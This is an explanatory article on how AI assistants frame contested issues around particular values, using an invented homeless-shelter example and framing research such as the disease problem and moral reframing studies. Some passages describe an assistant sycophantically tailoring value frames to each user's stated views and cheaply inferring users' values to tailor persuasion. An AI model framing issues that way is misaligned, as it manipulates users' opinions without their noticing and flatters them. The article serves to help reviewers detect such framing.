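# Value framing by AI assistants and its influence on what users believe

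## What value framing is and how an assistant does it

Value framing means presenting an issue so that one value, such as liberty or fairness, appears to be what is at stake. People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about policing, taxes and other contested issues. They disagree on these issues partly because they have different views of what is worth protecting and what is worth giving up for it. An assistant can frame an issue around one value without saying anything false or recommending anything.

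A resident might ask an assistant whether the city should open a homeless shelter. Suppose everyone accepts that about 400 people sleep outdoors in the city, and that the shelter would have beds for 120 of them, cost $3 million a year, and be two streets from a school. The three answers below are invented for illustration.

- Compassion: "This is about how the city treats people with nowhere to go. About 400 people sleep outdoors, and the shelter would bring 120 of them inside. It would cost $3 million a year, on a site two streets from a school."
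- Public safety: "This is about whether the streets around the site stay safe. The shelter would stand two streets from a school and take in 120 of the 400 people who sleep outdoors, at $3 million a year."
- Thrift: "This is about what the city gets for its money. It would spend $3 million a year, or $25,000 a bed, to house 120 of the 400 people who sleep outdoors. The site is two streets from a school."

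Every answer includes all four facts, and the price per bed is just the total price divided by the number of beds. The answers differ in their opening sentence, the order of the facts, and which fact gets the most space.

*Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's overview of his own theory, defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's life. Each person ranks values, such as safety, by importance. An attitude is narrower, a judgement for or against a specific thing, such as a shelter on a particular site. A factual belief is one that evidence could show to be true or false, for instance that 400 people sleep outdoors. A frame is the part of a message that indicates which considerations bear on the issue. In the shelter answers, the frame is mostly in the first sentence.

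Two residents can agree on every fact about the shelter and still disagree about building it, because one ranks safety above compassion and the other does the reverse. Attitudes usually touch several values at once, and according to Schwartz, the trade-off among those values guides the attitude. In one of his examples, the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who prioritized conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree. This correlation doesn't show whether bringing up a value changes anyone's mind, which only an experiment can settle.

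Users may also often miss a value frame. Schwartz (2022) writes that values seldom affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them when a choice sets one cherished value against another. The thrift answer presents no such clash, so a resident who reads it may think about the price per bed without noticing that the answer has left out a choice between values.

Value framing is easy to confuse with false claims and open advocacy. If the thrift answer had put the cost at $6 million, that would be a false claim, and anyone with the city budget could correct it. The actual answer has no false claim for a fact-checker to correct. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a reader of the safety answer may conclude that shelters raise crime, though the answer doesn't include that claim. An assistant that openly advocates, by writing "the city should build it," has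 shown its position, so the user can argue with it or discount it.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, can overlap with value framing. If an assistant gives the safety answer to a user who has complained about people sleeping in doorways and the compassion answer to a user who volunteers at a soup kitchen, it is using value framing to be sycophantic. If it gives both users the thrift answer, it is still framing the issue, but it isn't flattering either of them. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by asking the same question with different stated opinions and comparing the answers.

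The shelter answers use emphasis framing, which stresses some relevant considerations over others. This differs from equivalency framing, which puts the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. The presence of a frame does not settle whether such an answer is also manipulative.

### Two vocabularies of values

To record which values an answer stresses, researchers need a list of values, and they mostly take it from one of two theories. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which he derives from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction, and what groups need to survive.

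| Group | Values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature. Benevolence: the welfare of people one deals with often. |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself. Conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms. Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. |
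| Self-enhancement | Power: status, and control over people and resources. Achievement: personal success by social standards. |
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action. Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge. |
| Shared by self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself. |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have similar motives, and a person can pursue them together. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking novelty tends to undermine custom. He reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. A later version divides the circle into nineteen narrower values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured users' values with the 57-item questionnaire for that version. They also divided the circle more coarsely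 into a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). Researchers studying influence can use the circle to check whether a person who moves towards one value also moves away from its opposite.

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, is narrower. It covers only intuitions about right and wrong, so it leaves out pleasure and personal success. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit or contribution), making six foundations. They consider liberty, honour and ownership possible additions. The theory describes how people make moral judgements without claiming that their intuitions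 are good.

Neither vocabulary fits the shelter example neatly. Compassion for strangers goes under universalism in Schwartz's scheme, since benevolence concerns people one already knows, and under care in moral foundations theory. Public safety clearly falls under security for Schwartz, but moral foundations theory has no separate foundation for it, so one labeller might choose care (for the schoolchildren) and another authority (for public order). Thrift appears on neither list. A labeller could file it under proportionality if the answer dwelt on what taxpayers deserve for their money, but would otherwise have to choose a category that fits poorly or leave it out. Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought were missing from his survey and found no new basic value. But his list sorts people's broad motives, and arguments about a city budget are more specific,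 so a reviewer of answers on spending should probably add thrift as a category.

Recording the name of a value is also not enough, because opponents can claim the same one. In *Value Poaching*, Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues (2015) studied rival frames that appeal to the same values for competing political ends. In the shelter example, one answer can stress the safety of children walking to school, while another stresses the safety of people who would otherwise sleep in a doorway. A record that listed only "security" would not distinguish the two answers, so it also has to note whether the shelter is presented as serving the value or harming it.

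### Where the emphasis appears

Rahman and colleagues give the example of a person offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner would rather stay. An assistant can list points on both sides and leave the decision to the user, but "apparent balance can conceal unequal emphasis" if most of the text is about the career. They write that a model chooses which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each one. In answers about the shelter, those choices can appear in at least seven places.

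- Selection. An answer that leaves out the 400 people sleeping outdoors has removed most of the case for compassion, though everything left in it is true.
- Order and length. An answer might open with four sentences on cost and close with half a sentence on the people who would sleep there.
- Loaded words. "Vagrants", "the homeless" and "unhoused neighbours" can refer to the same 400 people.
- The main trade-off. If an assistant describes the issue as compassion against cost, safety has dropped out before the user starts to think. If it describes the issue as compassion against safety, the money has.
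- Follow-up questions. An assistant may end by offering to look up crime figures near other shelters, or by offering to explain what happens to people whom a full shelter turns away. The user's next question will often be the one on offer.
- Summaries. A user who asks for the main points of a three-hour council meeting has no easy way of seeing which speakers the assistant dropped.
- Writing suggestions. When a resident drafts a letter to the council with an assistant's help, the suggested sentences bring their own emphasis, and the resident then signs them.

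Follow-up questions and summaries matter more than their place on such a list suggests. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots for news, across 45 markets, reported asking follow-up questions, the most common use. 34% had chatbots summarise news, and 33% asked them to assess a source's reliability. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking through to sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% always or often clicked through, so more than half of those users click through less often. The figures are self-reported, and people may have described their habits too favourably.

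### Where the emphasis comes from

Some value framing comes from training data, and it can arise without anyone intending it. A language model learns by predicting text, so if most of the text about shelters in its training data reports neighbourhood objections, it will tend to produce objections when someone asks about shelters.

In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This passes on the raters' priorities along with their judgements of clarity and accuracy. In their review of earlier work, Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that standard preference training narrows the range of values in a model's answers, and that the people who supply the preferences disagree widely across cultures. They also cite a series of audits in which commercial models' answers came closest to the values of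 Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. That pattern held when researchers paraphrased or translated the questions, although particular answers do change with the wording.

Instructions are a more deliberate source of value framing. They can come from the developer that trains the model or from an operator, a business that builds its own product on the model. A city finance department, for example, might tell its assistant to mention the cost to taxpayers in every answer. An assistant instructed to favour a side or a value is called steered. An unsteered assistant has no such instructions, but its training may still have left it with a slant, a consistent lean towards one side of a dispute.

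The last two sources change from one conversation to the next. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and an answer based on three articles from a taxpayers' association will probably focus on cost, whatever the model's own tendencies. The user's wording also affects emphasis. An assistant that directly answers "Is it safe to put a shelter near a school?" will focus on safety. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations, so if a parent asked about school places in March, an answer about the shelter in June may begin with the school. Rahman and colleagues cite research which found that the values in deployed models' answers depended on the task and partly mirrored the user's own.

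A reviewer can seldom tell from a single answer which of these produced it. The safety answer could come from any of them, or several at once. To find out, the reviewer has to change one thing at a time, by asking from an account with no history, turning off the search, or rewording the question.

### How many people ask

Chatbots are now common, but few people rely on them for information about public affairs. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that about half of US adults use chatbots for some purpose. About four in ten use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Haner (2026) found in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and 1% preferred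 chatbots to other ways of getting news. In the countries the Reuters Institute surveys, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year and was about three times as common in the youngest age group as in the oldest.

Questions about elections are rarer still. In Van Green's survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, 76% of that group looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults, but the estimate is rough because only 427 respondents had used chatbots for the election.

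Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults in March, asked more broadly about politics and found higher use. In that survey, 24% used chatbots to check something they had seen or heard, 23% used them to learn about a current issue, and 56% never used them for politics. 63% were uncomfortable with the idea of using one to help decide their vote. That objection does not apply to an assistant that only lays out the considerations, but such an assistant can still frame them.

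Many people also read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Not all of these summaries concern public issues, but a resident who types the shelter question into a search engine may well get a framed answer above the links.

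### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer first needs to establish what the assistant emphasises. One answer that stresses thrift is weak evidence, since the next user may get a different one, so the reviewer needs many answers to the same question and to variants of it. The reviewer then needs to test whether the emphasis influences users by comparing them with people who read something else or nothing. This second step is necessary because an assistant could stress thrift in nine answers out of ten without changing anyone's opinion of the shelter.

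If users do change their views, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and data alone cannot settle the question. A resident who changes her mind after first learning about the running costs may be better informed, but she may also have stopped considering the people outdoors. The right response, if any is needed, depends partly on where the emphasis came from. An operator can delete a sentence from its instructions in a minute, whereas the developer has to correct an emphasis that came from the training data, which takes far longer.

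## Distinguishing reworded facts from selective emphasis

When an assistant gives two different answers to the same question, a reviewer should first check whether both contain the same information. Suppose the assistant tells one user that a proposed shelter would bring 120 of the 400 people sleeping outdoors inside, and tells another that it would leave 280 of them outside. Both users can work out the same facts, so this is equivalency framing. If the assistant mentions the school two streets away to only one of them, the users learn different facts, and this is emphasis framing. The distinction affects how to interpret a change in users' opinions, because a new consideration can be a good reason to change one's mind, but it's harder to see how a change in wording could be.

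### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment on rewording. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. They had to choose between two programmes, treating the stated consequences as exact. One group read the consequences described in terms of lives saved, and another read them described in terms of deaths.

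| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, since 200 people live and 400 die under each. B and D are the same gamble, and all four programmes leave 200 survivors on average. Each student saw only one wording, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, reading the other version would have changed at least half the students' choices.

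Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows a preference for either the sure option or the gamble, but not a switch between them when the outcomes stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with their prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so the dead count as losses.

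A made-up scale shows how this reverses the choice. Suppose the felt value of lives is the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure option looks better. For losses, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Prospect theory also holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but that would multiply both negative figures and leave their order unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes the gamble on deaths seem even less bad.

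### How large the effect is

Most replications have found the effect, though usually a smaller one. In 2014, a project called Many Labs had 36 research teams repeat the experiment. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that their combined effect was between 53% and 67% of the original.

Gaines's own replication failed. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 US adults about loosening Covid restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake in their state. The sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when he described it in lives saved, a gap that chance could easily explain. He had expected a real pandemic to make people think harder and resist the wording. But the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid, which suggests the opposite, though the group was too small for a firm result. His study also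 looks like an exception, since most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that he compared it with were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, though none matched the original.

The psychologist David Mandel argued that the two versions aren't strictly equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with more precise wording.

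The framing effect shrinks when people have another cue, such as a party label. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman reports an experiment in which students saw either the original problem or a version with party labels. Without labels, 68% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 24% when it was described in terms of deaths, a gap of 44 points. The gap fell to 15 points when the sure option carried the name of the student's own party and the gamble that of the other party, and to 11 points when the labels were swapped. An assistant's choice between "saved" and "die" therefore probably matters less on issues where users already know their party's position.

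Druckman notes that the disease problem's wording and numbers produce one of the strongest framing effects on record, so a reviewer shouldn't expect every rewording to have as large an effect. Simpler rewordings, such as calling beef "75% lean" instead of "25% fat", reliably change how people rate a product. But *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that meta-analyses have found very small and mostly insignificant effects from stressing the benefits of an action instead of the drawbacks of not taking it. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found that moral judgements differed by about half a standard deviation between people who read positive wording and people who read negative wording. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results made this difference smaller.

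### The two kinds of framing and the dispute over the word

Druckman separated equivalency framing from emphasis framing, which researchers had often treated as the same thing. One of his examples of emphasis framing is a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

He drew the line because he wanted to know whether framing effects show that citizens are incompetent. If people support an economic programme that brings 95% employment and oppose the same programme when it brings 5% unemployment, a government can't tell what they want. Someone who turns against the rally after hearing about public safety may simply have decided that safety matters more than free speech in this case. (Whether a speaker who brings this about has persuaded or manipulated that person is a separate question.)

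Some cases fall between rewording and selective emphasis. In an early survey, 36% of Americans said they would let Communist newspaper reporters into the country. The figure rose to 73% when the interviewer first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in, although the question about Communist reporters was worded the same way. Druckman considers this closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question introduces a new consideration, fairness between the two countries. By the same reasoning, the order of points in an assistant's answer can be a form of emphasis even if no fact changes.

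Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, want to reserve the word "framing" for equivalency. They mainly object that messages with different content may also differ in argument quality, so an emphasis experiment can't separate the effect of a frame from ordinary persuasion. They also think that emphasis framing overlaps with two older ideas, agenda-setting (heavy coverage makes an issue seem important) and priming (whatever people have recently thought about becomes the standard they judge by). In their view, framing proper works only on people who already hold a mental pattern that fits the frame, while making a topic more prominent affects nearly everyone to some degree, so counting both as framing would make framing look more common and more powerful than it is. At the very least, they ask researchers to specify "equivalence" or "emphasis" each time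 they use the word.

The argument against the narrow definition is that it leaves out most of what journalists and politicians do. Journalists always have to choose what to include in a story, but seldom between two logically identical sentences. De Vreese and Lecheler, in *Framing Theory*, accordingly define a news frame by what it emphasizes and what it plays down. In a count that Kühberger cites, about 60% of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 studied emphasis and about 20% studied equivalency. The broad definition also remains in use despite the proposal to narrow it, since Brugman's 2025 encyclopedia entry, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, covers both.

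The narrow definition is also hard to apply consistently. Cacciatore and colleagues suggest extending equivalence framing to images. In their best evidence, an experiment, researchers made a candidate more likeable by blending the candidate's face with the viewer's own, but the blended face is hardly the same information as the original.

The minimum demand is easy for a reviewer of assistants to meet, and worth meeting. Under the full proposal, most value framing would no longer count as framing, because it works by emphasis. But the objection about content still stands. If an answer that leaves out the school increases support for the shelter, the missing fact may explain the increase even if users had the same values in mind.

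### What a choice of words gives away

It may be rational to respond differently when the same fact is reworded. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that researchers had used the wrong test of equivalence. Two phrases are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing from the speaker's choice between them. People don't choose phrases at random, so logically equivalent phrases are often not information equivalent.

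Suppose "A" and "B" are logically equivalent phrases, and C is a background condition that matters to the listener. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when C holds than when it doesn't, then by Bayes' theorem, hearing "A" makes C more probable than hearing "B" does. A rational listener should therefore take the speaker's choice of phrase into account.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe experiments showing that speakers tend to mention whatever exceeds the reference point, the level they would normally expect. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if black was the rare colour on the die, but only 36% did so if it was the common one. A listener who couldn't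 see the die, and thought both kinds equally likely, could use those shares to work out the chance that black was the rare colour. It would be 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%, after a description in terms of black, and about 21% after a description in terms of white.

Listeners pick up on this without noticing. In another experiment, participants given a full glass and an empty one were asked to pour water from one to the other and then put either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup on the table. They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Word choice can also reveal an opinion. Participants were much more likely to describe a research team by its success rate when they had read that the team was impressive than when they had read that it was incompetent, although the success rate was the same. A patient who hears a treatment's mortality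 rate instead of its survival rate therefore has some reason to suspect that deaths are unusually common.

It's less clear whether leakage explains the disease problem. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people the full facts, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option therefore reveals something about the speaker's preference. But participants mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem doesn't do, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much leakage matters there.

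*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,593 people on sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which affirms equality but implies that boys set the standard. An assistant trying to be even-handed could easily write such a sentence. In the first experiment, participants read a report with sentences of this kind, or with the two groups swapped, and then chose which gender was naturally better at maths. Later they named the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among the 29% who didn't name the comparison, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did name it, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who did better on a separate test of inferring implied meanings were also more likely to choose the group that served as the standard. So skill with language seems to make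 people more open to this kind of framing, though some readers who notice the implication reject it.

Readers have to infer what an assistant's choice of wording indicates about the facts. Assistants learn phrasing from human writers, so they have probably picked up some of those writers' habits, such as giving the mortality rate when deaths are unusually common. But other things also shape their wording, including the operator's instructions. If a hospital has told its assistant to always give survival rates, it will say "90% survival" whether the treatment is better or worse than usual, so the choice of wording gives no information about how the treatment compares. A patient who finds that wording encouraging is making an unsound inference, though the same inference might be sound if a doctor had chosen the words.

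A reviewer could measure this by adapting the dice experiment. In every conversation, the reviewer would tell the assistant that 60 of the shelter's 120 beds are occupied. In half of the conversations, the reviewer would add that 30 beds were occupied last month, and in the other half, that 90 were. If the assistant writes "half full" equally often in both halves, users can't learn anything about the trend from that choice of words.

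### Loaded labels

Labels are hard to classify because two of them can refer to the same thing and still imply different judgements of it. In the standard example, Americans have favoured more government assistance to "poor people" but opposed it for "people on welfare". Some researchers treat this as a pure effect of wording. Druckman objects that many poor people aren't on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups. "Assistance to the poor" can also include help from programmes that nobody calls welfare, so a respondent can support the broader aim and dislike the narrower programme without contradiction.

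"Forbid" and "not allow" are closer to true equivalents. In US surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, 44% to 48% of people would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. In another of his examples, from the start of the Gulf War, a majority wanted "to use military force" but a majority did not want "to engage in combat". Those two phrases are less equivalent, because some respondents may have thought of air strikes as force but not as combat.

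A reviewer can classify a pair of labels by asking whether both refer to exactly the same people or things, and whether someone could accept one and sensibly reject the other. "Vagrants" and "unhoused neighbours" can both refer to the 400 people sleeping outdoors, but a resident can agree that 400 people sleep outdoors while denying that they are vagrants, or that they are neighbours. Each label adds a small claim about how the city should regard these people, and a reviewer should count that claim as content.

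### A procedure for comparing two answers

The whole classification comes down to whether a reader could derive each answer from the other without new information.

1. Split both answers into separate claims, including any sentence about what the issue is really about. Treat a loaded label as a claim of its own.
2. Try to derive every claim in the second answer from the first, using only arithmetic and the meanings of words. Then do the same in the other direction. If a derivation needs an outside fact, it fails.
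3. If every claim follows in both directions, the answers differ only in wording. Note what a user might infer from each choice of words.
4. If some claims don't follow, list what each answer adds or leaves out. The difference is then at least partly one of emphasis.
5. Record differences in order and length separately, because the derivation test can't detect them, and count them as emphasis.

The pair of answers below is invented.

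- "The shelter would bring 120 of the 400 people sleeping outdoors inside, at $3 million a year."
- "The shelter would leave 280 of the 400 people sleeping outdoors where they are, at $3 million a year."

If the shelter fills up and nobody finds a bed elsewhere, each answer follows from the other by subtraction, so they differ only in wording. A user might still take the first as a mild recommendation and the second as a sign that the shelter is too small. If the second answer had left out the total of 400, users couldn't do the subtraction, and the reviewer would have to list the total as an omission.

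The other pair is the public safety and thrift answers about the shelter from the previous section. Their facts pass the derivation test, but their opening sentences don't follow from each other. The safety answer presents the issue as whether the streets around the site stay safe, and the thrift answer presents it as what the city gets for its money. A reviewer would list those two claims as additions and note that the safety answer puts the school first among its facts, while the thrift answer puts it last. The pair is therefore a case of emphasis framing.

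## Predicting how far a value frame moves opinion

Political psychologists use a weighting model to describe the trade-off behind an opinion. The model roughly predicts whose opinion a value frame will change and in which direction. Researchers have been testing it since the 1990s.

### The weighting model

In this model, a person's attitude to a proposal is a weighted sum:

attitude = sum of (weight of each consideration × its evaluation)

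The evaluation is how good or bad the proposal looks on one consideration alone. The weight is how much that consideration counts in the person's decision, and the weights add up to 1. If the sum of the weighted evaluations is positive, the person supports the proposal.

Suppose a resident gives the shelter +3 for helping people in need, −2 for its cost and −1 for its effect on nearby safety. She then reads the thrift answer.

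| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight before | Weight × evaluation | Weight after | Weight × evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people in need | +3 | 0.40 | +1.20 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Cost | −2 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| Nearby safety | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Attitude | | | +0.30 | | −0.45 |

She supported the shelter before reading the answer and opposed it afterwards, though she still expected it to do the same amount of good, cost the same and carry the same risk. The answer moved 0.15 of her weight from help to cost, and because she scores those two considerations 5 points apart, her attitude fell by 0.15 × 5, or 0.75.

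The same multiplication works for any frame and shows who is easiest to sway. This resident was nearly undecided, so she would have changed sides after moving just over 0.06 of her weight. A neighbour with the same evaluations might give 0.70 of his weight to help, 0.20 to cost and 0.10 to safety. He starts at +1.60, and the thrift answer would leave him at +0.85, still in favour.

The effect also depends on which consideration loses weight. If the safety answer moved 0.15 of the first resident's weight from cost to safety, her support would rise from +0.30 to +0.45, because the cost bothers her more than the risk does. A resident who thinks the shelter would make the streets safer, by giving people in doorways somewhere to sleep, would support it more as she gave safety more weight. So a reviewer who finds that an assistant stresses safety can't assume that the assistant's answers turn people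 against the shelter.

A message can also change an evaluation without changing the weights. If the first resident learned that the running costs would rise every year, she might lower her score for cost from −2 to −4, which would make her attitude −0.30 with her original weights. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson made this distinction in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997), contrasting framing with theories of persuasion that focus on changes of belief. Researchers can't distinguish the two effects by asking only whether people support the shelter, because in both cases a supporter becomes an opponent.

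### The Klan rally experiments

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, ran two experiments on the Klan rally that Druckman later used as an example of emphasis framing. In one, participants watched a local news story that framed the rally either as a free speech issue or as a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The other experiment presented the frames on a simulated electronic news service and had the same result.

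A frame might move opinion by making an idea more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind faster. People would then rely on public order simply because they had just heard about it. Or the frame might make public order seem more important to people who already had both free speech and public order in mind. The researchers looked for both effects and found that the frames changed how important participants thought public order was, but not the relative accessibility of the two ideas.

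This result fits the weighting model, in which importance is the weight, but it doesn't prove that importance caused the change. The researchers could randomly assign the frames, but not how important public order seemed to each person. Someone who turned against the rally because the crowd looked frightening might have rated public order as important afterwards to justify that reaction. The lack of a difference in accessibility is also weaker evidence than it seems, since anyone who has just watched a story about a Klan rally has probably thought of both free speech and trouble.

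Still, the distinction matters for anyone who wants to correct a frame. If frames worked only by making some considerations come to mind more easily, an assistant that had stressed thrift could undo the effect by briefly mentioning the people sleeping outdoors. But if frames work by changing how important each consideration seems, a mention may not be enough, because the user has already thought of those people and decided that they matter less than the money.

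In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault asked survey respondents whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question opened with the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, and when it opened with the risk of violence, 45% did. This 40-point gap is the difference between two opposing frames, so it doesn't show how far either one moved opinion on its own. If 65% would have said yes to a question with no frame, each frame moved opinion by 20 points. If 80% would have, the free speech frame moved it by 5 points and the violence frame by 35.

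Value frames can also narrow what people think about. In *Values, Framing, and Citizens' Thoughts about Policy Issues* (2005), Brewer and Gross studied school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Supporters and opponents can both appeal to equality, since vouchers may give poor children more choice or may take money from the schools that most of them attend. People who read frames about equality wrote down more thoughts about equality but fewer thoughts overall. In the model's terms, some considerations were no longer part of the sum. An opinion poll would not detect this if the missing considerations balanced each other.

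### Matching a frame to the audience's values

If a frame works by adding weight to a consideration, it should work best on people who already hold the value it invokes. Schemer, Wirth and Matthes (2012) found something similar in Swiss referendum campaigns, where value frames influenced voting intentions more when they resonated with voters' existing beliefs. Campaigners can apply the same idea to opponents through moral reframing, which means arguing for the same position by appealing to the other side's values.

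Feinberg and Willer ran the studies that made this technique well known. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they had people read a pro-environmental message about either purity, with pollution presented as contamination, or harm. Conservatives who read the purity message expressed environmental views close to those of liberals. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage when the argument appealed to patriotism, and liberals became more favourable to military spending when it appealed to fairness. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write arguments to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten used that side's values.

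The technique also seems to work against a candidate. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports that, in the 2016 US presidential election, an argument based on loyalty made conservatives less supportive of Donald Trump than one based on fairness did. Liberals' support for Hillary Clinton fell more after an argument based on fairness than after one based on loyalty.

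These studies mostly assume that conservatives care about loyalty and purity and liberals about care and fairness. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, measured each person's top value instead. In three experiments on climate change with 3,455 people, care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives, so a message about purity would not match most conservatives' top value. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern, policy support and the belief that action can help, across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

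Other researchers have found no benefit from matching. *Green and Good?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 715 US adults saw climate messages with one of five moral frames. A frame that matched a person's own moral foundations neither increased support for climate policy nor made people rate the message as more effective. With at most about 143 people per frame on average, though, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as modest as the one that Reinero and colleagues found. Participants did rate mismatched messages as less effective, and Reinero and colleagues also found a disadvantage to mismatching. But a low rating is weaker evidence than a change of opinion, since people can dislike an argument and still be influenced by it.

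Moral frames may also make people less willing to compromise. Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) warn that such frames can make people see an attitude as a matter of right and wrong, and so deepen the moral divides that reframing was meant to bridge. For example, a resident who comes to support the shelter on grounds of compassion may become less willing to accept a smaller one. To detect this, a reviewer has to ask about compromise as well as support.

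### A test in real conversations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading or watching something that a researcher chose for them. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports a field experiment that tested moral reframing in live conversations. The experiment covered 1,034 voters and used 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. The canvassers listened for the values that each voter brought up and made their case in those terms, rather than guessing the voter's values from party or age.

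The tailored conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed policy attitudes. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations found no effect on abortion attitudes. Tailoring may explain the difference, but so may other differences between the studies, which had different canvassers and voters. Voters may also respond to being heard by a patient stranger, whatever values the stranger then appeals to. Interest in acting is easier to change than action itself, because saying yes on a doorstep takes little effort.

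This is the human study most relevant to assistants. An assistant can also infer a user's values from what the user writes and answer in the same terms, and it can do so for every user at almost no cost.

### Sources, rival frames and time

The same frame can work for one speaker and fail for another. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave participants identical frames but attributed them to different sources. He attributed arguments about government help for the poor to either Colin Powell, the former general, or Jerry Springer, the talk-show host, and articles about a Klan rally to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The frames moved opinion only when the source was credible. Accessibility alone would have trouble explaining this, since a tabloid can bring violence to mind as well as a newspaper of record can. People seem to consider whether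 the speaker is a good judge of what matters.

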